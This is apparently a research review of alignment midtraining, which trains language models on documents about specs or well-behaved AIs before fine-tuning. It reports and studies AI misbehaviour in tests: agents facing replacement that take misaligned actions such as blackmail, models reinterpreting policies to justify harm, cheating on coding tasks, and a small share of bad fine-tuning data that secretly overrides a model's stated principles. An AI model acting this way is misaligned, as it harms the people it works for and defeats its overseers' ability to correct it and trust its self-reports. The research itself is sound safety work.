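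The documents a model trains on before fine-tuning can determine how it generalises from ambiguous fine-tuning data. In a toy example, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model with 8 billion parameters on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit a liking for either affordable things or American things. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that gave affordability as the reason for the preferences, and the other on documents that gave American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political positions.

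They then tested two open 32-billion-parameter models, each in the role of a company email agent that finds out it may soon be replaced. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations without tools.

| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
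| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining alone did much worse than midtraining and fine-tuning combined. But with enough fine-tuning data that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining as with it. Both versions then took almost no misaligned actions, so a harder test might still reveal a difference.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misaligned actions. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Subrules lowered that to 12%, and explanations to 2%. This comparison isolates the effect of explanations better than the Claude experiments do, because the specs had the same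 rules and the two longer ones were the same length.

Anthropic uses a similar method on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues report that training an experimental Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well lowered its blackmail rate in a test from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

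### Effects that fade with distance

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic documents for about 1% of the training text. The documents described AIs that faced a temptation and chose well. On multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of situation, the models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents. On questions that had no matching documents, the figure fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the benefit survived fine-tuning, but all of these tests asked the model to pick one of two described actions. OpenAI later got a much less encouraging result with documents from this experiment.

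OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect would extend to realistic tasks. The company took one of its models, similar in size to o4-mini, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about good choices. A second copy trained on documents about bad choices, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, mostly on mathematics and code, and no safety training.

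On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. On chat tests, the two copies trained on documents usually scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests with agents, which included programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

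Surprisingly, documents about misbehaving AIs improved behaviour in chat. OpenAI suggests that documents about AIs making good or bad choices may both make alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If so, the improvement in chat did not come from the good examples.

### Stress tests

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which midtraining fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. In the main experiment, they trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both principles gave the same answer.

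When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in chat it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

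The result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both principles and only those 164 showed the model which to follow. Their reconstruction of Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 experiment is a harder test of midtraining's fragility, because the other examples favoured good behaviour. Replacing 2% of them with bad examples raised the midtrained model's rate of misaligned actions from 6% to 31%. The rate was 65% without midtraining, so midtraining still gave considerable protection. At 20% bad examples, the midtrained model's rate was back to 67%, about the same as before any alignment training.

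Another experiment tested whether models follow rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, while the documents covered all seven. On the remaining two, the largest model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% without midtraining. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples. This case matters most to developers because they can't demonstrate every situation in advance, and the documents helped with it, but not reliably.

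Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They checked whether the documents changed what the model learned from fine-tuning, or merely had a separate effect that would have appeared anyway. If $T$ is how often a model shows the value in question, with $M$ for midtraining and $F$ for fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, the test is whether

$$T(M,F)-T(\text{no }M,F)-T(M,\text{no }F)+T(\text{no }M,\text{no }F)>0.$$

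If the four figures were 60%, 45%, 55% and 40%, the result would be zero, because midtraining would add 15 points with or without fine-tuning. Of the twelve results, two for each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five showed no clear effect. Midtraining can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but it did not do so consistently at this scale.

### Why the midtraining studies disagree

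The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | General chat examples, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large, lasting improvement |
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Large improvement |
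| OpenAI | Fictional AIs making good or bad choices | Reasoning, with no safety training | Little effect far from the documents |
| Baines and colleagues | An invented charter | Examples of the task, or reinforcement learning on it | Partial and easily reversed |

The later training is the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues needed both documents and demonstrations to get their result. OpenAI left out the demonstrations to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment is closest to the midtraining-only version that worked poorly for Li and colleagues. Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect unless it rewards the same values. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, midtraining's advantage fell from 34 percentage points to 8 in a model that answered without reasoning first. In the experiment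 by Kutasov and colleagues, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it supported what the documents taught.

The content of the documents probably matters too. Anthropic's documents describe Claude, the character that later training teaches the model to play, whereas OpenAI used stories and articles about many fictional AIs. A shortage of documents is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues, although a different model might need more. Even without the documents, OpenAI's model also scored much higher on the multiple-choice questions than the small models had, so it had less room to improve on them.

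Two more positive results come from training on the desired behaviour itself. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* followed Li and colleagues' method with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that fine-tuning on chats instilled traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved alignment broadly. A more direct test would repeat OpenAI's midtraining experiment with two changes, made separately and then together. One would follow the documents with conversations that demonstrate good behaviour, and the other would replace the fictional scenarios with explanations of OpenAI's model spec.
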